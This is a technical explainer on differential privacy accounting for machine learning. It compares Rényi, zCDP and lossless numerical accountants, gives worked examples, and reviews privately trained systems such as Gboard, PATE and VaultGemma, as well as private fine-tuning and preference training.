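Pure differential privacy is much easier to explain than a Rényi guarantee. Kifer and colleagues want officials who set privacy policy to understand the numbers they choose, but find the parameters of RDP and zCDP hard to interpret. A person can understand that taking part will multiply an attacker's odds by at most 3. A limit on the ninth moment of those odds means little to most people, and to turn it into a risk, someone must choose a threshold or estimate how likely the harm already was.

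Rare losses can also affect many people when a dataset covers a whole population. With the census noise, the privacy loss for a record whose replacement would change the statistics as much as possible has a mean of 2.63 and a standard deviation of 2.29. It has about a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 13.5, which would multiply an attacker's odds by more than 700,000. About 331 of the 331 million people in the 2020 census could have a loss that large. Pure differential privacy with ε = 2.93 would keep the change in an attacker's odds within a factor of 19 for everyone.

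The usual reply is that the pure ceiling is a poor guide to ordinary risk. Kifer and colleagues call pure differential privacy the strongest of the definitions they compare, but add that it may overestimate the danger even from extremely powerful attackers. The problem grows with the number of releases. For the 10,000 randomised responses discussed earlier, the pure total of 100 would allow an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of 10⁴³, which gives the respondent no reassurance. The same releases also satisfy zCDP with ρ = 0.5, which is reassuring because it implies that the probability of the odds growing by more than a factor of 22,000 is below 10⁻¹⁹.

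With mechanisms like these, an engineer can report both guarantees and give up nothing. The pure guarantee is lost only when the engineer switches to Gaussian noise. For a few simple counts, that may be a poor trade, because Laplace noise can give a small pure ε with little error. For a large neural network, the noise needed for a small pure ε would leave nothing to learn, and a pure ε in the hundreds would give no practical protection. The people in its training data therefore lose little protection without the pure guarantee, provided that the Rényi bounds are small at orders high enough to make large privacy losses very unlikely.

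## Are other accounting methods tighter than Rényi accounting?

Accountants that track the whole distribution of the privacy loss usually give a smaller ε for DP-SGD than Rényi accounting does, because they don't have to convert a Rényi curve to ε at the end. The main exception is training with fixed-size batches under replacement adjacency, where a Rényi bound from October 2026 often gives the smaller ε for long runs.

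### Finding a worst-case pair

The privacy loss compares two particular output distributions, but a guarantee has to cover every pair of adjacent datasets. An accountant therefore needs one pair of distributions, P and Q, that is at least as revealing as the output distributions for any two adjacent datasets. *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* (Zhu, Dong and Wang, 2022) calls this a dominating pair. For every ε, positive or negative, P and Q must require a δ at least as large as any two adjacent datasets do.

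P and Q do not have to come from real datasets. For some mechanisms, one pair of datasets is the most revealing at small ε and another at large ε, so no single pair is the worst case at every ε. Zhu and colleagues prove that a dominating pair exists even then, and that the dominating pairs for individual steps together cover the whole run, even when each step depends on earlier outputs.

### From the pair to δ

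For DP-SGD with Poisson sampling and added or removed records, the pair is the one that Mironov, Talwar and Zhang used for their Rényi bound: plain noise, N(0, σ²), and the mixture (1 − q)·N(0, σ²) + q·N(1, σ²). A numerical accountant then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the distribution of the privacy loss for one step. In the running example, this loss has a standard deviation of about 0.0025.
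2. Cut off the extreme tails and round the loss to a grid of evenly spaced values, which gives a finite list of probabilities.
3. Convolve the list with itself until it covers all T steps. Convolution gives the distribution of a sum of independent losses.
4. Read off δ for any ε as the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L)), where L is the total loss.
5. Repeat the calculation with P and Q exchanged and keep the larger δ.

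Two randomised responses, each with ε = ln 3, illustrate steps 3 and 4. The total loss is 2 ln 3 with probability 9/16, zero with probability 6/16 and −2 ln 3 with probability 1/16. Only the first value exceeds ln 3, so for a total ε of ln 3 the required δ is 9/16 × (1 − 1/3), or 0.375.

Direct convolution is slow with thousands of steps and a fine grid. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (2019) introduced the fast Fourier transform to this calculation. The transform turns convolution into multiplication, so the accountant transforms the list once, raises each entry to the power T and transforms back. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021) gives the number of operations needed to transform a grid of n points as n log n instead of n². For 200,000 points, that is about 4 million operations instead of 40 billion.

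Rounding errors can also add up over the steps. *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2024; first published in 2021) introduces the PRV accountant, named after the privacy loss random variable, to reduce them. The accountant shifts the rounded losses so that their mean matches the true mean. The errors then tend to cancel, and their total grows with √T instead of T, which allows a much coarser grid. For the running example, the paper's formulas require about 200,000 grid points to keep the error in ε below 0.01. The accountant returns both an upper and a lower bound on ε, so the engineer can see how large the approximation error could be.

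### Other descriptions of the same distribution

The error-rate curve of f-differential privacy (f-DP) contains the same information as the privacy loss distribution. These curves compose exactly, but the resulting curve rarely has a simple formula.

By the central limit theorem, the curve after many DP-SGD steps approaches that of a single Gaussian release. Early f-DP accountants used this limit directly, which is fast but can understate ε. In the running example, the limit is a Gaussian release with μ = 0.254, which gives ε = 0.94, but the exact value is about 0.95. Gopi and colleagues found that the limit significantly understated ε at q = 0.001 and σ = 0.8.

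Zhu and colleagues use the characteristic function, the average of e^(itL) for every real number t, where i is the square root of −1. A Rényi accountant tracks the average of e^((α−1)L), so the characteristic function is the same average with an imaginary exponent. Its logarithms add up over the steps, as Rényi bounds do, and numerical integration then recovers δ without a grid chosen in advance.

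### Why a Rényi account of the same pair cannot win

A numerical accountant computes the exact δ for its worst-case pair, apart from controlled rounding. A Rényi accountant using the same pair must convert its Rényi curve to a δ. The converted δ must hold for that pair, so it cannot be smaller than the exact one. Accountants that avoid this conversion are therefore called lossless.

The table compares the two methods on identical settings. All rows use the tighter Rényi conversion or published Rényi results.

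| DP-SGD run | Rényi ε | Lossless ε |
|---|---|---|
| Running example: q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000, δ = 10⁻⁵ | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| q = 0.005, σ = 1, one pass (T = 200), δ = 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 | 0.59 |
| The same for 100 passes (T = 20,000) | 4.95 | 4.62 |

The last two rows come from Ponomareva and colleagues. For one pass, Rényi accounting gives twice the ε of the other method, and nearly all of that ε comes from the conversion. At order 10, which is close to the best, the 200 steps contribute only 0.06 and the conversion contributes 1.17. A higher order would reduce the conversion's contribution, but with so little noise, the gain from sampling starts to disappear at order 11. After 100 passes, the privacy loss itself is much larger, and the two results differ by only 7%.

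The gap between Rényi and lossless accounting can be sizeable even when ε is large. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) reports ε values of 1, 4.23 and 8 under lossless accounting at three privacy budgets, and 1.46, 5.32 and 9.83 under Rényi accounting for the same runs. It attributes the difference almost entirely to the conversion from Rényi to (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

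At a fixed ε, Rényi accounting can give a much larger δ than lossless accounting. For σ = 0.8, 1,000 steps and ε = 1, *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) gives a δ of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ by Rényi accounting and 9.9 × 10⁻⁹ by lossless accounting, which is about 3,400 times smaller. The tighter bound lets engineers add less noise for the same privacy guarantee. In *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD* (2022), models that predict ad clicks improved at every privacy level after the switch to lossless accounting, and they improved most at small ε.

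### Running costs and numerical limits

A Rényi accountant computes the bound for one step at each order and multiplies it by T, the number of steps, so accounting for a longer run takes no more computation. The running time of the PRV accountant grows roughly with √T when all steps have the same settings, and with T^1.5 when they all differ. In their 2021 paper, Gopi and colleagues found the PRV accountant about 100 times as fast as an earlier Fourier accountant, which became unstable beyond 2,000 steps.

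Later methods reduced the running time further. Refining the grid during the calculation brings it down to a power of log T. *The Saddle-Point Accountant for Differential Privacy* (Alghamdi, Asoodeh and colleagues, 2022) combines the central limit theorem with bounds on rare events, and its running time does not depend on T when the steps are identical. The running time of the *Edgeworth Accountant* (2022) is also independent of T for DP-SGD. Accounting now takes seconds, while training can take days, so speed is seldom a good reason to prefer Rényi accounting.

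Very small values of δ are a better reason to use Rényi accounting. The PRV software accepts only δ above 10⁻¹⁰, and in a test with a known answer its bounds became meaningless below 2 × 10⁻¹¹. VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ is barely above the 10⁻¹⁰ limit. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* describes a case at ε = 4 in which numerical instability made the lossless bound on δ larger than the Rényi bound. Rényi conversion uses only the logarithm of δ, so it does not have this problem.

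### When a Rényi account can use a different pair

The argument for lossless accounting assumes both accountants start from the same worst-case pair. In *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, Bok (2026) shows that they can start from different pairs when batches have a fixed size and adjacent datasets differ by one replaced record.

Suppose every other record has a clipped gradient of −C along some axis, and the record that differs has C on D and −C on D′. On D, a batch with this record has a sum 2C higher than a batch without it. On D′, including the record doesn't change the sum. D therefore produces a mixture of two Gaussians, and D′ produces a single Gaussian. Exchanging D and D′ gives a second pair, with the single Gaussian first.

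A lossless accountant needs a pair of distributions P and Q for which the total amount by which P exceeds γQ is, at every threshold γ, at least as large as for any adjacent datasets. The final guarantee uses only γ = e^ε, which is at least 1, but composition also depends on thresholds below 1 because the total loss combines positive and negative losses. The first pair is the worst case at thresholds of 1 and above, and the second is the worst case below 1. The accountant therefore has to combine them into an artificial pair that matches the worst case in both ranges. No adjacent datasets produce such a pair, so the accountant overestimates the privacy loss, and the overestimate adds up over the steps.

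A Rényi accountant has to satisfy only one condition, at one order α. It needs the largest divergence of that order that any single candidate pair can produce. Each candidate has three centres for its Gaussian noise: one for batches without the record, one for batches with D's version and one for batches with D′'s version. No two centres are more than 2C apart. Bok proves that the worst case is always an isosceles triangle in two dimensions, so a computer only has to search over its shape. For small q, the triangle is equilateral, and the bound for one step is approximately

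R(α) ≈ α · q² · (e^(4/σ²) − e^(2/σ²)).

This matches the leading term that Birrell and colleagues had found, but Bok's complete bound is smaller. It is probably still slightly loose, because three gradients of length at most C cannot all be 2C apart.

Bok also compares the methods in the limit of many steps and a small sampling rate. Both bounds then approach those of a single Gaussian release, whose parameter μ is larger when the release reveals more. By Bok's formulas, the lossless accountant's μ is higher than the Rényi account's by about 17% at σ = 2, 14% at σ = 4 and 9% at σ = 8. The Rényi account still loses some tightness in the conversion, so its final bound is tighter only if that loss is smaller than the lossless accountant's excess.

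The table gives some of Bok's results for δ = 10⁻⁶.

| q | σ | Steps T | Bok's Rényi ε | Lossless ε | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 2 | 250 | 1.03 | 0.33 | +216% |
| 0.0025 | 2 | 64,000 | 4.77 | 5.31 | −10% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 250 | 13.77 | 10.27 | +34% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 1,000 | 2.44 | 2.51 | −3% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 32,000 | 15.83 | 18.16 | −13% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 8,000 | 2.37 | 2.55 | −7% |
| 0.04 | 3 | 1,000 | 5.22 | 5.68 | −8% |
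| 0.04 | 8 | 250 | 0.74 | 0.73 | +2% |

The Rényi account does worst in short runs with a low sampling rate, where the conversion contributes most of its ε, and at σ = 1, where its curve rises steeply even at low orders. Its largest advantage over the lossless accountant across all results is about 13%, while its ε can be more than three times as large. In some long runs, the older bound by Birrell and colleagues also gives a smaller ε than the lossless accountant. For q = 0.0025, σ = 3 and T = 64,000, it gives ε = 2.53, compared with 2.65 for the lossless accountant and 2.41 for Bok's bound.

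The result does not apply to Poisson sampling with added or removed records, where both accountants use the same pair. It also does not show that lossless methods must give looser bounds than Rényi accounting with fixed-size batches. Bok's argument covers only the standard approach, which finds a dominating pair for one step and composes it. Another approach might avoid the artificial pair, but dropping some of the thresholds gives invalid guarantees. Since both accountants give valid upper bounds for the same training run, an engineer can compute both and report the smaller ε.

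### Where Rényi bounds remain the workable tool

A numerical accountant returns an answer for one choice of settings, whereas a Rényi formula shows how the answer depends on them. Researchers can use such a formula to prove how much noise an algorithm needs. Rényi bounds are also useful inside numerical accountants. Gopi and colleagues suggest using one to decide where to cut off the tails of the loss distribution.

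Rényi bounds also suit analysts who decide how to spend a privacy budget as the analysis proceeds, because the simple filter that works at a fixed Rényi order can fail with whole loss distributions. Riess and colleagues add that some methods for tracking each person's privacy loss separately, and some for choosing training settings, rely entirely on Rényi bounds. They also note that the tightest analysis of the exponential mechanism uses zCDP.

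For a new mechanism, the worst-case, or dominating, pair of distributions may be unknown. Zhu and colleagues proved that one always exists, but their proof constructs it from the mechanism's full curve of δ against ε, which the engineer may not have. Without a dominating pair, a loss distribution computed for one pair of datasets gives no guarantee for other pairs. Bounding a moment of the privacy loss at a few orders, as Rényi accounting does, can be much easier than finding a dominating pair.

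Gopi and colleagues mention DP-SGD-JL, a version of DP-SGD that saves memory with random projections. A Rényi accountant cannot handle it because its privacy loss has no bounded moments, but a numerical accountant can.

### Which number to report

Reporting a single (ε, δ) pair discards most of what any accountant calculates. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, propose reporting the μ of Gaussian differential privacy instead. They compute the error-rate curve with a numerical accountant, then find the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve does not overstate the protection given by the computed curve. The central limit approximation, by contrast, can overstate it.

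The main example is a CIFAR-10 image classifier with a reported guarantee of ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, trained with σ = 9.4, q = 0.33 and T = 2,000. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the computed curve limits an attacker's detection rate to 61%. The (ε, δ) guarantee alone does not rule out any detection rate below 99.95%. A μ of 1.57 reproduces the 61% limit.

Values of μ are also easier to compare than values of ε. Researchers often choose δ according to the size of the dataset, so published values of ε often come with different δs. For example, a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ has μ = 1.26, so it is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which has μ = 1.31. At δ = 10⁻⁵, a μ of 0.5 corresponds to an ε of about 2, a μ of 1 to about 4 and a μ of 2 to about 10.

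Gomez and colleagues measure how much each kind of report loses by calculating its "regret", the amount by which both error rates on the true curve would have to fall before the curve was no better than the reported guarantee.

| Reported guarantee | Regret, the CIFAR-10 run | Regret, Laplace noise with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| μ-GDP | 0.10% | 3.70% |
| (ε, δ) at δ = 10⁻⁵ | 21.70% | 3.42% |
| ρ-zCDP | 21.80% | 4.83% |
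| RDP | 20.80% | 3.38% |

A regret below 1% means the report overstates an attacker's maximum advantage, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, by at most two percentage points. Gomez and colleagues found that the regret for DP-SGD stays below 1% if σ is at least 2 and T is at least 400. The noise in the 2020 US census also fits well, with μ = 2.702.

The proposal works less well for other mechanisms. For randomised response, the regret is 5.8%, and μ greatly overstates the risk at low false-positive rates. A mechanism has no finite μ if it can fail completely or is known only by one (ε, δ) pair with a positive δ. In such cases, Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing the tightest guarantee available, such as the full curve or ρ, together with the usual ε.

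They also argue that μ is a valid bound even if nobody reports its regret, so any two values of μ are comparable. This is their answer to the objection that μ and its regret are just another pair of numbers, like ε and δ.

That reply is too strong, however, for DP-SGD with random batches. A strict μ-GDP guarantee covers every false-positive rate, and so implies a Rényi curve below αμ²/2 at every order. Sampling hardly lowers DP-SGD's curve at very high orders, so μ must be at least √T/σ. For the CIFAR-10 run, this minimum is 4.76 rather than 1.57. The regret at μ = 4.76 would be about 21%, similar to that of zCDP, which also has to hold at every order.

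This matters little in practice, because the smaller μ fails only at false-positive rates far too low for any attacker to use. But it means that a guarantee of μ = 1.57 also leaves out some extremely rare events, much as δ does, with no figure for how rare they are. The paper is also inconsistent, because its table of converted results gives μ = 1.3 for a classifier with the same accuracy and (ε, δ) guarantee.

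For long DP-SGD runs with moderate noise, μ is still a much better summary than a single (ε, δ) pair. Engineers can make either summary easier to check by also publishing σ, q, T, the batch sampling method and the definition of adjacency. Anyone can then recompute the whole privacy curve, or apply a tighter accountant when one appears.

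## Where does Rényi accounting protect the training data of real models?

The published guarantees for Google's keyboard models and for PATE, a method in which many models vote on labels, were calculated with zCDP or Rényi accounting. Google's language model VaultGemma and recent private fine-tuning experiments use numerical accounting instead. Most software libraries now offer both kinds of accounting.

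### Accountants in the software libraries

Opacus, Meta's PyTorch library, first came with a Rényi accountant. According to Opacus' *Privacy Engine*, the documentation of its main interface, the default is now the PRV accountant, a numerical one, and Rényi and Gaussian accountants are still options. An engineer who reruns old code without choosing an accountant can therefore get a lower ε for the same training, even though the model is no more private. In the running example, ε would fall from 1.04 to 0.95.

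Google keeps its accountants in a separate package, dp_accounting. Google's *Privacy Accountant* describes a numerical accountant that is generally tight but can be slow, and a Rényi accountant that is faster but not tight in general. Some mechanisms may work with only one of them. Neither is the default, so the engineer has to create one or the other. By default, both compare datasets that differ by added or removed records.

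JAX-Privacy, a library for Google's JAX framework, reuses this package, dp_accounting, instead of implementing its own accountant (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026, *JAX-Privacy*). Users first choose between the Rényi and the numerical accountant (JAX Privacy, *JAX & Flax API*). The Rényi option has 116 orders, 50 of them between 1.01 and 8 and the highest at 512 (DeepMind, *Source code for jax_privacy.accounting.accountants*). The dense grid at low orders helps with large values of ε, and the high orders help with small ones. Raising the top order from 64 to 512 lowers the smallest ε that the simple conversion can give at δ = 10⁻⁵ from 0.18 to 0.02.

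Mironov, Talwar and Zhang released their Rényi calculation for random batches in TensorFlow Privacy, Google's older library. Some newer tools keep a Rényi accountant as a backup. For example, NVIDIA's Safe Synthesizer first tries a PRV accountant and switches to the Rényi accountant from Opacus if the numerical calculation fails to converge.

### Google's keyboard models

Google trains the next-word prediction models in Gboard, its phone keyboard, by federated learning, in which each phone computes an update from its stored text and sends only that update to a server. The server clips each phone's whole update to length C and adds noise to the sum. The privacy guarantee therefore covers everything one device contributes, which is much stronger than covering a single message.

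In 2022, Google published a guarantee of ρ = 0.81 for a Spanish-language model. A year later, Xu and colleagues at Google reported values of ρ between 0.2 and 2 for more than twenty keyboard models. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the tighter conversion rule gives an ε of 8.9 for the Spanish-language model and between 4.2 and 14.9 for the keyboard models.

These models cannot easily benefit from random sampling. Phones take part only when available, for example while charging, so the server cannot give every phone the same independent chance of joining a round. Google instead used DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), an algorithm that correlates the noise of different rounds so much of it cancels out.

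Suppose training takes 1,024 rounds and each phone contributes once. Every version of the model depends on the running total of the updates so far. If the server adds independent noise with standard deviation σC in each round, the noise in the final total has standard deviation √1,024 · σC, or 32σC.

The server can do better by adding noise to the sums of blocks of rounds:

1. Divide the rounds into blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 rounds, and add independent noise to the sum of each block.
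2. Each phone's update enters 11 blocks, one of each size. It can therefore move the list of block sums by a distance of up to √11 · C, or 3.3C.
3. To keep the same ρ as before, give each block noise with standard deviation 3.3σC.
4. Build each running total from at most 10 blocks. Its noise then has a standard deviation of at most √10 × 3.3σC, or about 10.5σC.

The largest error in any running total is now about a third of what it was, with the same privacy guarantee. Successive totals share blocks, so their noise is correlated.

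Matrix factorisation generalises this idea by searching for the best pattern of correlations. The program multiplies the matrix of all the run's clipped gradients by an encoding matrix and adds independent Gaussian noise to the result. *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (2022) scales the encoding matrix to sensitivity 1, so the whole run counts as a single Gaussian release. If the noise multiplier is z, ρ is 1/(2z²) however many steps the run takes.

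This suits zCDP well because, without random sampling, the Rényi curve is a straight line that ρ describes exactly. Only the conversion to ε introduces a loss, which is small. For a single Gaussian release with ρ = 0.81, the exact ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ is 8.5, compared with 8.9 from the Rényi rule. *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* still uses a numerical accountant, both for its own method and for the DP-SGD runs it compares against.

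The keyboard guarantee covers what someone can learn from the finished models, but not what Google's server receives. Xu and colleagues trained only two of the models with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. They also pretrained on public text, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Someone who types on two phones counts as two devices, so the group rule applies to them.

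### Models that vote on labels

PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) protects training data by adding noise to votes rather than gradients. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) describes the method, which splits the private data into separate parts and trains an ordinary model, called a teacher, on each. The teachers vote on labels for public, unlabelled examples. PATE adds Laplace noise to the vote counts and releases only the label with the highest noisy count. A student model learns from these labels, and only the student is published.

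One private record can affect only one teacher, and so only one vote on each example. If that teacher changes its vote, one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1. With Laplace noise of scale 20, each released label satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = 0.1. The table shows the totals for 100 labels on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 1,000 labels on SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

| Account | MNIST, δ = 10⁻⁵ | SVHN, δ = 10⁻⁶ |
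|---|---|---|
| Plain addition (δ = 0) | 10 | 100 |
| Advanced composition | 5.80 | about 26 |
| Rényi, worst case for every vote | 5.30 | 21.6 |
| Moments accountant, using the actual votes | 2.04 | 8.19 |

The worst-case Rényi totals follow from Bun and Steinke's rule, which gives each label a ρ of 0.005, and are only slightly better than the totals from advanced composition. Most of the improvement comes from using the agreement among the teachers, as in the last row.

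When the teachers agree, labeling an example adds little to the privacy loss, because one changed vote is very unlikely to change the result. Suppose 250 teachers label a digit and the program adds Gaussian noise with σ = 40 to each count. If 240 teachers vote for 7 and 10 vote for 1, the chance that the noise produces a different winner is at most about 1 in 9,000. If the vote is 130 to 120, the bound is 52%. In the first case, the output is almost certainly 7 with or without any particular record, so it reveals almost nothing about that record.

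An account still has to cover the rare runs in which another label wins. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) uses Rényi bounds at two higher orders to limit how much those runs can reveal. It combines them with q, the probability that another label wins, to get a bound at a lower order that approaches zero as q does. For each vote, the program uses the smaller of this bound and the worst-case bound, then adds up the results at each order.

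The 2018 version also replaced Laplace noise with Gaussian noise. The worst-case curve for one vote is α/σ², twice the usual Gaussian curve, because two counts can change at once. Gaussian noise has thinner tails, so it overturns a clear majority less often. Papernot and colleagues put the chance of a wrong winner at about 10⁻⁷ when the lead is four times σ, but their formula gives about 0.002 for two candidates, so the advantage over Laplace noise is much smaller than they suggest.

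Another change was to leave examples unlabeled when the teachers disagree. Before choosing each label, the program adds a lot of noise to the highest vote count and continues only if the result passes a threshold. This check uses a little of the privacy budget every time, but it avoids the votes that would use the most. It also improves accuracy, because labels on which the teachers disagree are more likely to be wrong.

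| Task | 2016 method: ε and accuracy | 2018 method: ε and accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.04, 98.0% | 1.97, 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | 8.19, 90.7% | 4.96, 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Adult (census records) | 2.66, 83.0% | 1.90, 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Glyph (150 printed symbols) | 4.3, 72.4% | 2.03, 75.5% | 82.2% |

For Glyph, the teachers released 10,762 labels with an ε of 2.03 at a δ of 10⁻⁸. Using the worst-case curve for each label would give an ε of about 10 at the same δ. When the program also skipped examples that the student could already label with confidence, ε fell to 0.84, with 73.2% accuracy.

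These results compared well with DP-SGD at the time, which Abadi and colleagues had used to reach 97% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 8. However, PATE also used unlabelled public images of the same kind, which its guarantee does not cover. The teachers themselves are also unprotected, so their owner must keep them secret.

The low ε values depend on the private votes, so publishing them could reveal something about the data. They also don't apply to a different dataset on which the teachers agree less. Papernot and colleagues describe how to release a noisy version of the privacy loss, which adds less than 50% to the original estimate.

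### VaultGemma

VaultGemma's guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence of 1,024 tokens comes from the numerical accountant in dp_accounting. *VaultGemma* lists 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.614. Such low noise is possible because each batch of about half a million sequences is a tiny fraction of the data. If the 13 trillion tokens of training text filled about 13 billion sequences, the sampling rate was about 0.00004.

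A Rényi account could not have supported VaultGemma's published ε = 2. With so little noise, sampling stops improving the Rényi bound at about order 8. At that order and this δ, the tighter conversion rule adds about 2.8 to ε before counting any privacy loss from the training itself, and lower orders would add more.

The guarantee is weaker than the small δ suggests, because δ is slightly above 1/n (about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ for 13 billion sequences) instead of far below it. This matters less with Gaussian noise.

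Private training made the model considerably less capable. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with GPT-2, a non-private model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
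| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

*VaultGemma* describes its results as comparable to those of non-private models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap to Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's data and older training methods. The largest relative loss is on TriviaQA, which tests details that may appear only a few times in the training data.

### Private fine-tuning and made-up facts

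Most developers cannot afford to train a language model privately from the start, so they apply DP-SGD only when fine-tuning an existing model on their own sensitive data. The guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. *VaultGemma* points out that the base model may already have memorised personal details from its pretraining data, and private fine-tuning does not erase them. Calling the fine-tuned model "private" can therefore mislead people whose data was used in pretraining.

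Fine-tuning experiments also show how privacy affects the accuracy of what a model writes. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They used DP-SGD from Opacus with a numerical accountant, and protected sequences of 512 tokens. The test articles were written after the model's pretraining, so the model could not already have memorised them.

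The researchers asked each model to write an article from its title, then had another model split the text into single claims and check them against the real article. The table shows the average percentage of supported claims.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
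| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

On the AI articles, private fine-tuning at ε = 8 removed all the benefit of training on them. The effect at ε = 16 was not statistically significant on that set, but human readers found a similar pattern. Among the better articles, they judged that the source supported 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the ε = 16 model's. Their judgments often disagreed with the automatic checker's, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

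Differential privacy is supposed to stop a model from learning facts that appear in only one record. These privately trained models wrote false claims in place of such facts, rather than writing less or staying general. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, which they suggest gives wrong words a better chance of being chosen. On articles from the original pretraining data, they found no significant difference between private and non-private fine-tuning, so the noise seems to interfere more with learning new facts than with remembering old ones.

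Repeating a fact in the training data helps a privately trained model learn it, but perhaps not enough. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per epoch, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times over the whole run. The experiment used one small model and only five facts at each frequency, so these thresholds may not apply to larger models and datasets.

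VaultGemma also made more false claims than the non-private Gemma models. On the science articles, 39.5% of its claims were supported, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2. VaultGemma's training data probably included these articles, but GPT-2 predates all of them.

### Training on people's preferences

Developers also train models on human choices between two responses to the same prompt. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. The choices can be sensitive even when the prompt and both responses are public, for instance if the prompt is about politics.

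Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, protect only the choice, and they do so under pure differential privacy. Their method, PrivDPO, relies on the fact that reversing a choice changes the gradient along a single known direction. It can therefore use a form of randomised response instead of adding noise to billions of coordinates:

1. Compute how strongly ordinary DPO would push the model towards the preferred response. Call this strength ψ, a number between 0 and 1.
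2. With probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), replace ψ with ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1).
3. Otherwise, replace it with ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), which pushes the model the other way.

At ε = 1, the strength becomes ψ + 0.58 in 73% of cases and ψ − 1.58 in the rest, so its average is still ψ. If the person had made the opposite choice, the same two updates would be possible, but with their probabilities swapped. The correction works like the one in the tax survey.

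Rényi accounting plays no part here because training uses each example only once, so there are no privacy losses to add up and ε stays at 1. For several passes, Jiang and colleagues add the ε values and say that Rényi accounting does not directly apply to their pure guarantee. An engineer who accepts a small δ could use it, since every pure guarantee implies a Rényi curve, but it wouldn't help for a realistic number of passes. With ε = 1 per pass and δ = 10⁻⁶, the zCDP total gives a smaller ε than plain addition only after nearly 90 passes.

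A three-billion-parameter model trained with PrivDPO at ε = 1 agreed with human preferences on 63.6% of test pairs from a set of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement was 64.8% without privacy and 60.3% when the program simply flipped some of the choices at random. DP-SGD reached only 55%, even at ε = 16.

The comparison with DP-SGD is uneven because DP-SGD protects the prompt and both responses as well as the choice, and the general settings for these experiments used batches of 64 examples, which is very small for private training. PrivDPO is a good option when the text is public. If people wrote the prompts, as users of a chatbot do, its guarantee doesn't protect the most revealing part of the record. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the base model learned before preference training, which may include some of the same preference data.

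## How far can the computed bound be from a training run's real privacy?

A computed ε is too small if the training program does something the accounting leaves out, such as shuffling the data or keeping the best of many training runs. It can also be too large, because the bound must hold even for the worst possible dataset and an attacker who sees every noisy gradient.

### Shuffled batches

Most training software shuffles the data once per epoch and cuts it into batches of equal size, but the usual privacy accounting assumes Poisson sampling, which includes each example in a batch independently with a fixed probability. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues trained on shuffled batches but computed the privacy bound for Poisson sampling, and *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) reports that state-of-the-art implementations often still do the same.

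*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* measured the resulting error for one epoch of 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁶. To compare the two kinds of batches fairly, it used zero-out adjacency, where D′ is D with one record replaced by a blank whose gradient is always zero. For Poisson sampling, this gives the same ε as removing the record.

| σ | Rényi ε, assuming Poisson sampling | Lossless ε, assuming Poisson sampling | True ε with shuffling |
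|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.43 | 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | – | 0.031 | above 0.26 |

At σ = 0.5, shuffling the data adds almost no protection beyond that of the noise. Processing the data in a fixed order would give an ε of 10.997.

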